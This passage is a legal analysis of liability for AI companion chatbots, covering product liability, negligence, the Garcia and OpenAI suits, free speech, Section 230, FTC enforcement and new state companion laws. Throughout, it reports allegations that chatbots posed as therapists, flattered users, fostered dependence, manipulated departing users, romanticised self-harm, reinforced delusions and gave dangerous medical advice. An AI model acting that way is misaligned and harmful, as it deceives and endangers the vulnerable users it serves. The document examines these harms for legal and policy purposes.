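Negligence concerns the company's conduct. The claimant must prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable company would have been, and that this caused her injury. Nina could argue that the company released Leo without testing its answers to messages about self-harm.

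*A Liability Framework for AI Companions*, by the legal scholar Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero, argues for applying product liability to companions. Companies earn more when users stay longer, so they design companions to hold attention, which fosters dependence and sometimes addiction. Gordon-Tapiero argues that a court could treat such a design as defective, and that a company that knows its companion harms vulnerable users should at least warn them. Courts could then set standards case by case while users kept the benefits of companions.

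The design argument is the stronger half of the proposal. The wellness app Flourish never manipulated departing users in De Freitas and colleagues' tests, which is evidence that a safer design is possible. But the defendant would reply that lonely people value the same features that foster dependence, such as memory and warmth, and a court would have to weigh that benefit against the risk of dependence.

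The argument about warnings is weaker. In experiments by Spearing and colleagues, general warnings about mistakes barely changed what people believed. A warning about emotional dependence might work better, but a company could post one cheaply and keep selling the same product.

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, objects to strict liability for AI, arguing that courts can't know enough to weigh all its consequences, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. Damages for a visible injury might discourage systems whose benefits are larger but harder to see. The objection is weaker against a design claim decided by weighing risks and benefits, because the company can present the product's benefits to the jury.

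Users whose injuries are purely emotional face another limit. In *De Leon v. DraftKings*, an online gambling case, a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims because the state's product liability law requires physical injury, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. According to Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al*, her claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death, unjust enrichment, deceptive trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress.

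On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue, taking the complaint's factual allegations as true, as judges must at that stage.

Conway had to decide whether an app is a product. Courts generally don't treat ideas, words or images as products, and they have split over online platforms. Conway held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included failing to check users' ages, giving users no way to exclude indecent content, and programming characters with human mannerisms, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025). Conway reasoned that although conversations might have harmed Sewell, those design choices had made the conversations possible.

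In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Goldman calls the distinction between design and expression "completely nonsensical." Goldman argues that an app's design is itself expression, that nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does, and that the First Amendment bars courts from making an app check its users' ages. The last argument was weakened somewhat in June 2025, when the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, though that ruling doesn't settle what government may require of a chatbot.

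Goldman's second point poses a real difficulty for claims about personas. A character's human mannerisms are a matter of design, as an age check plainly is, but they consist of sentences such as "I miss you." Nina's claim might survive if she describes Leo's jealousy as a feature but fail if she describes it as something he said. Other judges may draw the line elsewhere. In the earlier social media litigation, a California state judge held that the platforms weren't products but let the negligence claims proceed.

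Conway allowed Garcia's negligence claim, reasoning that the defendants had released an app that created a foreseeable risk and that they could control that risk. She allowed the failure-to-warn claim because Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers. Goldman asks whether a parent who didn't use the app would ever have seen a warning. Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, finding that the company's conduct wasn't outrageous enough.

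The deception claims came closest to apparent agency. Garcia alleged that some characters insisted they were real people, and that others had labels such as "Psychologist" and "Therapist" and descriptions of their expertise. Conway let these claims proceed. Goldman thinks the labels sound more like gameplay than the marketing of licensed services. But the deception claims, unlike an apparent agency claim, didn't require Garcia to show that Sewell thought the company employed therapists.

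Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component. She alleged that Google had built the first version of the underlying model, contributed technology, helped integrate it into the app, and supplied the cloud computing. Garcia could also try to prove that Google had aided the wrongdoing, because Google employees had warned in 2021 that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. Goldman notes that Google hadn't yet had a chance to show how anyone responded to that warning.

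Goldman fears that this reasoning could make any firm that supplies a model strictly liable for what other firms build with it. That reading may be too broad, since Garcia alleged much closer involvement than just supplying a model. Still, unlike apparent authority, product liability can reach a developer that users have never heard of.

In January 2026 Garcia, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit for good cause, according to JURIST. Families in Colorado, New York and Texas also settled. Defendants in federal court have no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* by the free-speech group FIRE. The settlement ended the chance of a later appeal, so Conway's order remains the preliminary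 view of one trial judge.

### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). More suits followed in November, including one over the suicide of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin. His parents blame OpenAI's upgrade of ChatGPT to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

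The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, brought twelve cases, including *Raine*, into one proceeding called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. OpenAI supported the move and Adam Raine's father opposed it. The judge paused all the cases until a coordinating judge took over.

The lawyers who asked for coordination allege that ChatGPT's defective features include a memory that stores intimate details, mannerisms that convey human empathy, a tendency to flatter and agree, and constant availability. They also allege that these features lead some users to treat ChatGPT as the equivalent of a human therapist. In an agency claim, that belief would have to be reasonable and OpenAI would have to have created it. In a product claim, the confusion is itself one of the dangers, so even an unreasonable belief can help prove the case.

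The litigation has grown quickly. In July, Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that about two dozen suits had been filed, that lawyers expected 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

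Four more private suits followed on 14 October, the day eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness. His family alleges that ChatGPT started discussing philosophy with him without being asked, and that he came away believing that living meant suffering and dying would set him free. Tech Justice Law (2026), the advocacy group that helped file the suit, lists product liability, negligence, wrongful death and encouraging suicide among the claims in that case and two others. The plaintiffs in those two cases survived what they describe as psychosis caused by ChatGPT.

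Philosophical conversation is hard to classify under Conway's distinction. OpenAI will probably argue that the Habib family is suing over ideas. The family can answer that a product is defective if it pursues such ideas with a child for three months and never stops.

Other suits concern medical advice. The parents of Bowen Wan, who died after cutting her epilepsy medicine, sued OpenAI, as did a Florida pastor in July 2026. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, the pastor alleges that ChatGPT mixed inaccurate medical advice with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). A misrepresentation claim would suit him better than it would suit the Habibs, because he says he acted on statements that were wrong.

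Some claimants never used the product. The executor of Suzanne Adams's estate sued OpenAI after her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and himself. Soelberg's estate is suing separately, and OpenAI has failed to stop that suit, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Unlike apparent agency, product liability can protect bystanders such as Adams, but her estate must still overcome the argument that Soelberg's crime was his own act. OpenAI has made a similar argument about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, it told a federal court that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone.

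As of early December 2026, no court appears to have held a chatbot company liable for a death or physical injury. The Character.AI families settled before trial, and the coordinated OpenAI cases are far from trial. The number of lawsuits shows that lawyers think the claims are worth bringing, but that is weak evidence that a jury will agree.

Apparent agency isn't among the reported claims in *Garcia*, *Raine* or the October suits either. Plaintiffs' lawyers had little reason to include it, since OpenAI never presented ChatGPT as a therapist on its staff, and Sewell Setzer was attached to a character from *Game of Thrones*. The closest claim is the Wan family's allegation that ChatGPT effectively practised medicine, but it concerns the software's conduct rather than whom it seemed to represent.

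### Collecting from a bankrupt company

Character Technologies' finances suggest that lawsuits weren't the main cause of its bankruptcy, though the company partly blamed its legal troubles. It spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to 404 Media figures repeated in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). By August 2026 it was still losing $8–9 million a month.

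Character.AI owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its two buyers are reportedly paying about $45 million in cash, and the company must also pay the bankruptcy lawyers. Secured lenders are normally paid before injured users, so anyone with an unsettled claim may recover little unless the company had insurance.

This makes the component theory from *Garcia* more valuable, because a user who proved that Google supplied a defective component could collect from Google.

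### Whether a chatbot's words are protected speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to punish speech. It also applies to private lawsuits, because a court that awards damages is using government power. Character Technologies put the First Amendment first among its arguments for dismissing *Garcia*, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026).

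The company relied on cases in which families had failed to hold the makers of songs or games responsible for a suicide. Conway replied that the company had to explain how a chatbot resembles those media, not just list them. Courthouse News quotes her as "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech." Her qualification "at this stage" left the company free to argue the point again with more evidence. She also let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, according to a report carried by the Free Speech Center.

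A higher court could well have rejected Conway's reasoning. Goldman thinks that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the real question is who is speaking. An AEI article warns that companies would hesitate to develop generative AI if other courts decided its output wasn't speech.

A ruling that chatbot output is speech wouldn't end these cases. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, points out that the Constitution doesn't protect all speech and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. Massachusetts's highest court rejected Michelle Carter's free-speech argument when she appealed her manslaughter conviction for pressing her boyfriend to kill himself. Courts also enforce promises, punish fraud and hold doctors liable for bad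 advice, although all three consist largely of words.

An apparent-agency claim faces the free-speech defence more directly than a design claim does. Garcia could point to a missing age check, which is not a statement, but a claimant who relies on apparent agency has to show that the persona's words were wrongful, which requires discussing their content.

The free-speech defence would probably fail against Maya, who stopped taking lithium because the company's psychiatrist persona, Dr Hale, told her to. She would be suing over individual medical advice, and courts have long allowed malpractice claims over such advice. The company would have to argue that advice from software deserves more protection than advice from a psychiatrist. The defence is even less likely to defeat Dan's refund claim, since Clara's promise was part of a sale.

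Nina's agency claim is much more vulnerable to the free-speech defence. Leo's remarks about her friends were opinions and expressions of affection, much like the dialogue in a romance novel. Leo's replies about self-harm are different because they went to one person who had just described the danger she was in, whereas the makers of a song have no way of knowing that a particular listener is suicidal. Nina would therefore do better to sue over the company's failure to detect messages like hers and interrupt the conversation, and to use Leo's words as evidence of that failure.

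### Whose words Section 230 protects

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a lie on a social network, the victim can generally sue the user but not the network. The protection doesn't cover information that the service itself helped to create.

The main dispute is whether a chatbot's reply counts as the company's own information. In a suit over the Florida State shooting, the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI is responsible for creating ChatGPT's replies and so falls outside the protection, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*. A company could respond that its model only recombines other people's text and follows the user's instructions. That response is weak when the model produces a claim that nobody supplied,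 which is also why Google lost in Munich over its search summaries.

The law is less settled than some reports suggest. The Daily Journal said that the Section 230 defence doesn't apply to AI companies in wrongful-death cases, and Stan (2026) wrote in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts had rejected it for chatbots. Conway's order, the best-known ruling, wasn't based on Section 230, so it doesn't support either statement.

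Section 230 could weaken an agency claim more than a design claim when a member of the public wrote the character. The description "Doctor of psychiatry" most plainly presented Emilie as a psychiatrist. If a user wrote it, holding Character Technologies liable for displaying it would probably treat the company as the publisher of that user's words. The claimant could still rely on the replies that the company's model generated, but under agency law, agents can't create their own authority.

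Section 230 wouldn't help the companies behind Clara, Dr Hale and Leo, because they wrote the personas themselves.

The two defences are also in tension, because a company that calls the replies its own speech to gain First Amendment protection weakens its claim that somebody else provided them. Character Technologies partly avoided this problem in *Garcia* by relying on its users' right to receive the replies. Goldman observes that this let the defendants not say whether they were the publisher.

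### Europe's new rules for software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the user installs it or reaches it online. A firm that develops an AI system counts as a manufacturer and is liable if a defect causes injury, even if the firm was not at fault. The directive excludes free, open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially.

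A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people may expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users, and its ability to keep learning after release. A companion intended for teenagers would therefore have to be as safe as people may expect a product for teenagers to be. A company can also remain liable for defects that arise after release from software or updates it controls.

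The directive covers medically recognised damage to psychological health. If Nina lived in the EU and developed diagnosed depression, she could claim for it even if she had not hurt herself. New York's rule would bar that claim.

Courts can also help claimants prove their case by ordering the company to disclose relevant material, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, in countries that keep this defence.

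The directive doesn't remove the problem of separating a product from its content. Under its preamble, information such as the content of e-books and media files isn't a product, so a company might compare Leo's messages to an e-book. The better answer seems to be that the AI system is the product and the messages are how it operates, but no court has yet had to decide this. Timing may also cause disputes. If a company launches a companion in 2025 and replaces its model in 2027, the new rules may treat the result as a new product, provided the change is substantial enough.

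### What each route requires

In every row below, the claimant must also prove that the defendant's wrongful conduct or defective product caused an injury or loss that the law compensates.

| Route | What the claimant must prove about the company | What she must prove about her own beliefs or choices | Main obstacle for a persona claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design defect | It sold a product with an unreasonably dangerous design | Usually nothing | The court may treat the persona's words as ideas, not as part of a product |
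| Failure to warn | It knew or should have known of a danger and gave no adequate warning | A proper warning would have changed what happened | Users often ignore general warnings |
| Negligence | It owed a duty and took less than reasonable care | Usually nothing, though her own carelessness may reduce the award | The company holds most of the evidence about testing |
| Negligent misrepresentation | It carelessly made a false statement, through the chatbot or otherwise | She reasonably relied on the statement | Much of what companions say is neither true nor false |
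| Apparent agency | It made the persona look like its representative, and the persona's conduct would have been wrongful in a human | She reasonably believed this because of the company's conduct, and relied on it | Software may not qualify as an agent, and the claim depends on the content of speech |
| EU directive | Its product lacked the safety that people may expect | Usually nothing | The company may argue that the harm came from information and not from software |

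## Consumer protection, licensing and companion statutes

Product liability and negligence claims require an injured claimant. Consumer-protection and licensing laws let a government act against a misleading persona before it hurts anyone, and a court applying them doesn't have to decide whether software is an agent or a product. But often only the government can sue, and it usually asks for a court order or a fine rather than compensation for injured users.

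### The federal test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection agency in the United States, enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Its 1983 policy statement on deception has three parts:

1. A company says something, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. The FTC judges this from the viewpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the company mainly addresses one group, such as teenagers, the agency takes that group's viewpoint.
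3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers do or decide about the product.

Apparent authority also depends on what a reasonable person was led to believe, but it requires a more specific belief. In an agency claim, Maya, who stopped taking lithium on the advice of the psychiatrist persona Dr Hale, would have to show that she thought the company was providing her psychiatric care. The FTC would only have to show that the words "Dr Hale, your psychiatrist" were likely to give reasonable subscribers a false idea of the service, and that this mattered to their decisions. It wouldn't have to prove that Maya or anyone else was actually injured, according to a legal outline published by the advertisers' association ANA.

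Fine print also matters less than it did in Rhea Sampson's case, because the FTC's statement warns that it may not be enough to correct a misleading claim.

The test can apply to a persona that claims no qualifications. The FTC has found deception where a sales representative misled customers about why he first contacted them. A companion app does something similar if it notifies a user that the character is lonely when the company just wants the user back. The company would reply that no reasonable adult thinks software gets lonely, which is a better answer for an app aimed at adults than for one that 13-year-olds use.

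Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, argues for a ban on undisclosed advertising when AI companions recommend products, because the user reasonably thinks he is talking to a companion and not to a seller. Figueroa accepts that the loss to each user will probably look trivial, so hardly anyone would sue. An agency can act on behalf of all the affected users.

The FTC can also stop practices that are unfair but not misleading. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. This might cover the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues studied, since promising one more thing before the user leaves isn't necessarily deceptive. But under the agency's 1980 statement on unfairness, emotional harm doesn't ordinarily make a practice unfair.

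Consumers can't sue under the FTC Act themselves, but every state has its own ban on deceptive business practices, and most let consumers sue, as Megan Garcia did in Florida. Many of these laws compensate only for lost money or property, so Maya might get her subscription fees back but nothing for her broken hip.

### The robot lawyer

The FTC has used deception law against a company that gave its AI product a professional title. DoNotPay advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". In a complaint announced in September 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its AI lawyer performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features.

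DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The final order required it to pay $193,000 and to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The FTC told people who commented on the proposed order that the company also can't advertise, without evidence, that an online service performs professional work like a human.

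The case partly answers the objection that an AI advisor's title can't mislead people who know they are using software. Nobody could have thought that a "robot lawyer" was human, but the FTC treated the title as a claim about how well the product worked, and faulted the company for having no evidence for it. On that reasoning, the company behind Dr Hale would need evidence that the persona performs like a psychiatrist.

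Still, a settlement with one company isn't a court ruling, and $193,000 is a small sum. DoNotPay also wrote its own slogan, whereas a user may have written Emilie's title.

### The inquiry into companion chatbots

On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about their chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta Platforms, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). The agency used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone.

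The FTC asked the companies how they had evaluated the safety of chatbots acting as companions and what they told users and parents about the risks. It also asked how they make money from engagement and how they develop and approve characters, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb. The answers about approval would help a claimant arguing apparent authority, because they would show what each company knew about its personas. But companies' answers to such orders are largely confidential.

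As of early December 2026, the FTC doesn't appear to have published its findings or sued a companion company. In the summer of 2026 it opened a wider investigation into whether Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies had broken the FTC Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which relays reports by CBS and ABC. In October it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Companions seem to have become a smaller part of the FTC's work on AI, while the states have taken the lead.

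### What the states allege

Kentucky sued Character Technologies on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) called it the first chatbot harm case brought by a state. A month earlier, 42 attorneys general had written to more than a dozen technology companies asking for better safeguards against flattering and delusional replies.

The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* also names the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas Adiwarsana, as defendants. That may matter now that the company is bankrupt, because Kentucky can't collect a fine from it in the ordinary way, and the founders aren't reported to have filed for bankruptcy themselves.

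Kentucky alleges that Character.AI's chatbots posed as mental health professionals, according to Route Fifty's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026). The State AG Report notes that the state also objects to chatbots modelled on celebrities and popular children's characters. The state contrasts these allegations with the company's marketing of its product as "harmless chatbots for interactive entertainment", a phrase WDRB, a Louisville broadcaster, quotes from the complaint.

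The word "entertainment" would help the company against an agency claim, but in a deception claim the state can challenge the word "harmless" directly. The state must show that the chatbots were dangerous and that the promise of safety mattered to users or their parents, but not that anyone thought the company employed therapists.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the state alleges that OpenAI falsely advertised to parents on LinkedIn that ChatGPT had "always-on teen safety protections". The Capitolist's *Florida accuses OpenAI, CEO of deceptive practices* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of deceiving Floridians about the "true nature" of ChatGPT.

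Florida's complaint cites an international study in which about 45% of chatbots' answers about world events contained errors or misrepresented the news. That may contradict a claim to be reliable, but it doesn't show whether the protections for teenagers worked. The suit also includes product liability and negligence claims, and the state is seeking civil penalties and limits on collecting children's data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

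Later that month, OpenAI confirmed that several other states had subpoenaed it over user safety while it was preparing to go public, Fortune (2026) reported.

On 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts, alleging that it broke state consumer-protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults (BNN Bloomberg, *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI*, 2026). The suits focus more on how ChatGPT presents itself than on any title it claims. The states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win people's trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan attacks (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

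Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe while it was "pretending to be their fake friend". OpenAI responded that it has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack, including parental controls and break reminders. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with tighter safeguards.

The states may find it hard to prove deception from ChatGPT's tone alone, because an agreeable manner isn't a statement. They have a stronger argument if they can show that OpenAI promised safety while it knew about the danger, or if their laws also prohibit unfair practices. No court has yet tested either argument against OpenAI. But states have used similar laws against social media companies with some success, and the October suits came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT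 hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

### Laws written for companions

New York's companion law took effect in November 2025. Operators of AI companions must tell users in the state, at the start of an interaction and every three hours if it continues, that they aren't communicating with a human. Operators also need a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to a crisis service. Only the attorney general can sue, for penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

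California's law closely follows New York's, according to *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026), but it also lets users sue. *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243; California Legislature, 2025) applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in the state. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes chatbots used only for customer service, so it would not cover Air Canada's.

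This definition avoids two problems with apparent authority. It depends on what the chatbot can do, not how the company presents it, so it probably covers some general assistants as well as apps sold as companions, according to the lawyers Eichen and Leong in *Adam's Law* (2026). It also makes the platform responsible even when a member of the public wrote the character.

The operator has two main duties towards adults. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human, the operator must display a clear notice that it isn't. The operator also can't let the chatbot talk to users without maintaining and publishing a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. Fraser and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's figures that ChatGPT alone has more than a million conversations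 a week about suicide, so even a protocol that rarely fails will fail some people.

Anyone who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of their actual damages and $1,000 per violation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this right has drawn attention because the damages could be large.

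Nina, the 19-year-old who hurt herself after her AI boyfriend, Leo, romanticised her thoughts of self-harm, could use this law if she lived in California. The notice wouldn't help her, because she knew Leo was software. But if the company had no protocol, or one that didn't refer users like her to a crisis service, she could argue that the violation led to her injury. She wouldn't have to show that she believed anything about the company.

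The company's best defence would be that it had a protocol that didn't catch her message, since SB 243 requires an operator to maintain a protocol but not to guarantee that it will always work. Courts will also have to decide whether distress without physical harm counts as "injury in fact", and whether each bad reply is a separate violation. If they answer yes to both, the statute would give users a way around the usual limits on compensation for emotional harm.

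### Stricter rules for children

California strengthened its rules on 10 September 2026 with SB 1119, called Adam's Law, presumably after Adam Raine. An operator must either work out each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. Operators that admit children must assess the risks before releasing a chatbot and undergo independent audits.

The statute, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is unusually specific about personas. The operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from telling a child that it is conscious, human or capable of emotion. The operator must do the same to stop it from showing romantic interest in the child, using excessive flattery, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging breaks. The chatbot must not try to diagnose or treat the child unless it is a regulated medical device. By default,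 it doesn't remember earlier conversations or send push notifications, and a child can use it for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

Public prosecutors can enforce the law, and a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can sue. Leo's design alone would almost be enough to violate the law if the company let 17-year-olds use him, but Nina is two years too old to sue under it.

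Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, which include a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is AI and measures against sexual content. Most of the replacements start on 1 July 2027. For the six months in between, California's companion laws seem to give minors fewer specific protections than they have now, although the crisis protocol stays in force.

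New York has also passed a stricter law for minors, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bars developers from designing chatbots with 12 kinds of unsafe feature, such as pretending to be human or encouraging self-harm, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Providers must check users' ages and offer a method that doesn't require government identification. Colorado's 2026 law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, Eichen and Leong report.

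These are a small part of what legislatures considered. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states that year.

Fraser and colleagues think such laws address too narrow a set of harms, and that companies shouldn't be free to exploit a user's attachment just because they follow the listed rules. They propose a general duty of care that would also apply to adults. Companies would object that such an open-ended duty gives them little idea of what to change. Negligence law already imposes a broad duty in many situations, so the proposal would help users most where courts have been reluctant to recognise one, such as in cases of emotional harm.

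### Chatbots with health titles

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) deals with advisor personas more directly. Older laws prohibit people from using titles that falsely imply a health licence, and the bill lets licensing boards enforce those laws against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such a title in its advertising or functionality. It also bans wording that implies a licensed human is giving the advice. The bill took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory*.

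The company behind Dr Hale would have difficulty defending itself under this law, because it chose the title and advertised it. Emilie's case would depend on what "functionality" means. Character Technologies could argue that a member of the public used the title and the company merely hosted it, but the law covers a system that uses the term, whoever first typed it, and the model used such terms each time Emilie described her credentials. Each use is a separate violation, so a popular character could produce thousands of them.

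The ban on implying that a licensed human is involved is easier to avoid than the ban on titles, because a notice that the character isn't a real person contradicts that implication. The ban on titles applies even without the implication.

AB 489 lets the licensing boards enforce it but gives patients no new right to sue. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025) reports that a doctors' association and a union sponsored the bill, and that the board supported it and planned to create an enforcement code for it. Maya could use a violation only indirectly, to support a negligence claim. California courts can presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a safety law and caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent. She would still have to show that the false title, and not just the bad advice, led to her fall.

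Other states regulate the service as well as the title. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists can use AI for administrative work, but they can't let it communicate therapeutically with clients or make treatment decisions by itself. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada's 2025 law prohibits AI providers from representing that their systems can provide mental or behavioural health care.

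Dr Hale would break both laws. Leo probably wouldn't, unless his conversations with Nina had become therapy. The Illinois law may also stop people from using a chatbot that works, as Therabot did in the Dartmouth trial. A patient who can't afford a therapist may have no better option.

### Chatbots that practise law

Every state restricts who can practise law, and some plaintiffs have accused AI companies of practising without a licence. MillerKing, a small Illinois law firm, sued DoNotPay on this ground in 2023. A federal judge dismissed the case because the firm hadn't shown that it had lost clients or income, and did not decide whether software could practise law.

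In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago. It alleges that ChatGPT practised law by helping a woman reopen a dispute she had already settled with the insurer, and that answering her filings cost it money. Its complaint is that the chatbot helped its opponent, so a licensing rule meant to protect clients could end up limiting the help they get.

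Users who received bad legal advice have to prove more than the lack of a licence. The bridal designer in *Craddock v. OpenAI*, for example, would still have to show that her confidentiality agreements were defective and that the defects caused her a loss.

### Whether federal law will override the states

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a budget bill provision meant to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

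The order also required the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require AI systems to alter truthful answers. On 1 July 2026 the agency asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI systems that answer questions, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). The proposed statement concerns political bias, so it has little to do with companions. It would also be hard to argue that requiring a chatbot to disclose that it is AI makes it less truthful.

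An executive order can't cancel a state statute. The order instead asked officials to draft a federal law that would override state laws, except those on child safety. Congress doesn't appear to have passed such a law by early December 2026, and California and New York both enacted new chatbot rules that autumn. If Congress acts, rules that protect adults are more likely to be overridden than rules for children.

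Companies could also challenge the state laws under the First Amendment. Courts often allow governments to require short factual statements, such as a notice that a chatbot is AI. A ban on flattery or simulated affection is easier to challenge, because it restricts what the chatbot can say.

### What an injured adult can recover

| Law | Who must comply | Who can enforce it | What an injured adult could recover under it |
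|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | Most businesses | The FTC | Perhaps a refund, if the agency obtains one |
| State bans on deceptive practices | Most businesses | The attorney general and, in most states, consumers | Often lost money, seldom compensation for bodily injury |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion platforms | Anyone injured by a violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
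| California AB 489 | AI developers and deployers | Health licensing boards | Nothing directly |
| Adam's Law (California) | Operators, with most duties only for those that admit children | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer harm | Nothing |
| New York's 2025 companion law | Operators of AI companions | The attorney general | Nothing directly |
| Illinois' therapy law | Anyone offering therapy | The state licensing department | Nothing directly |

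Of the companion and licensing laws in the table, only SB 243 gives an adult a new claim for compensation, and its duties towards adults concern disclosure and self-harm. An operator could meet these duties and still sell a companion that flatters its users, discourages them from seeing friends and pleads with them not to log off. The companion could also give dangerous advice about medicines, as long as it didn't claim to be licensed.

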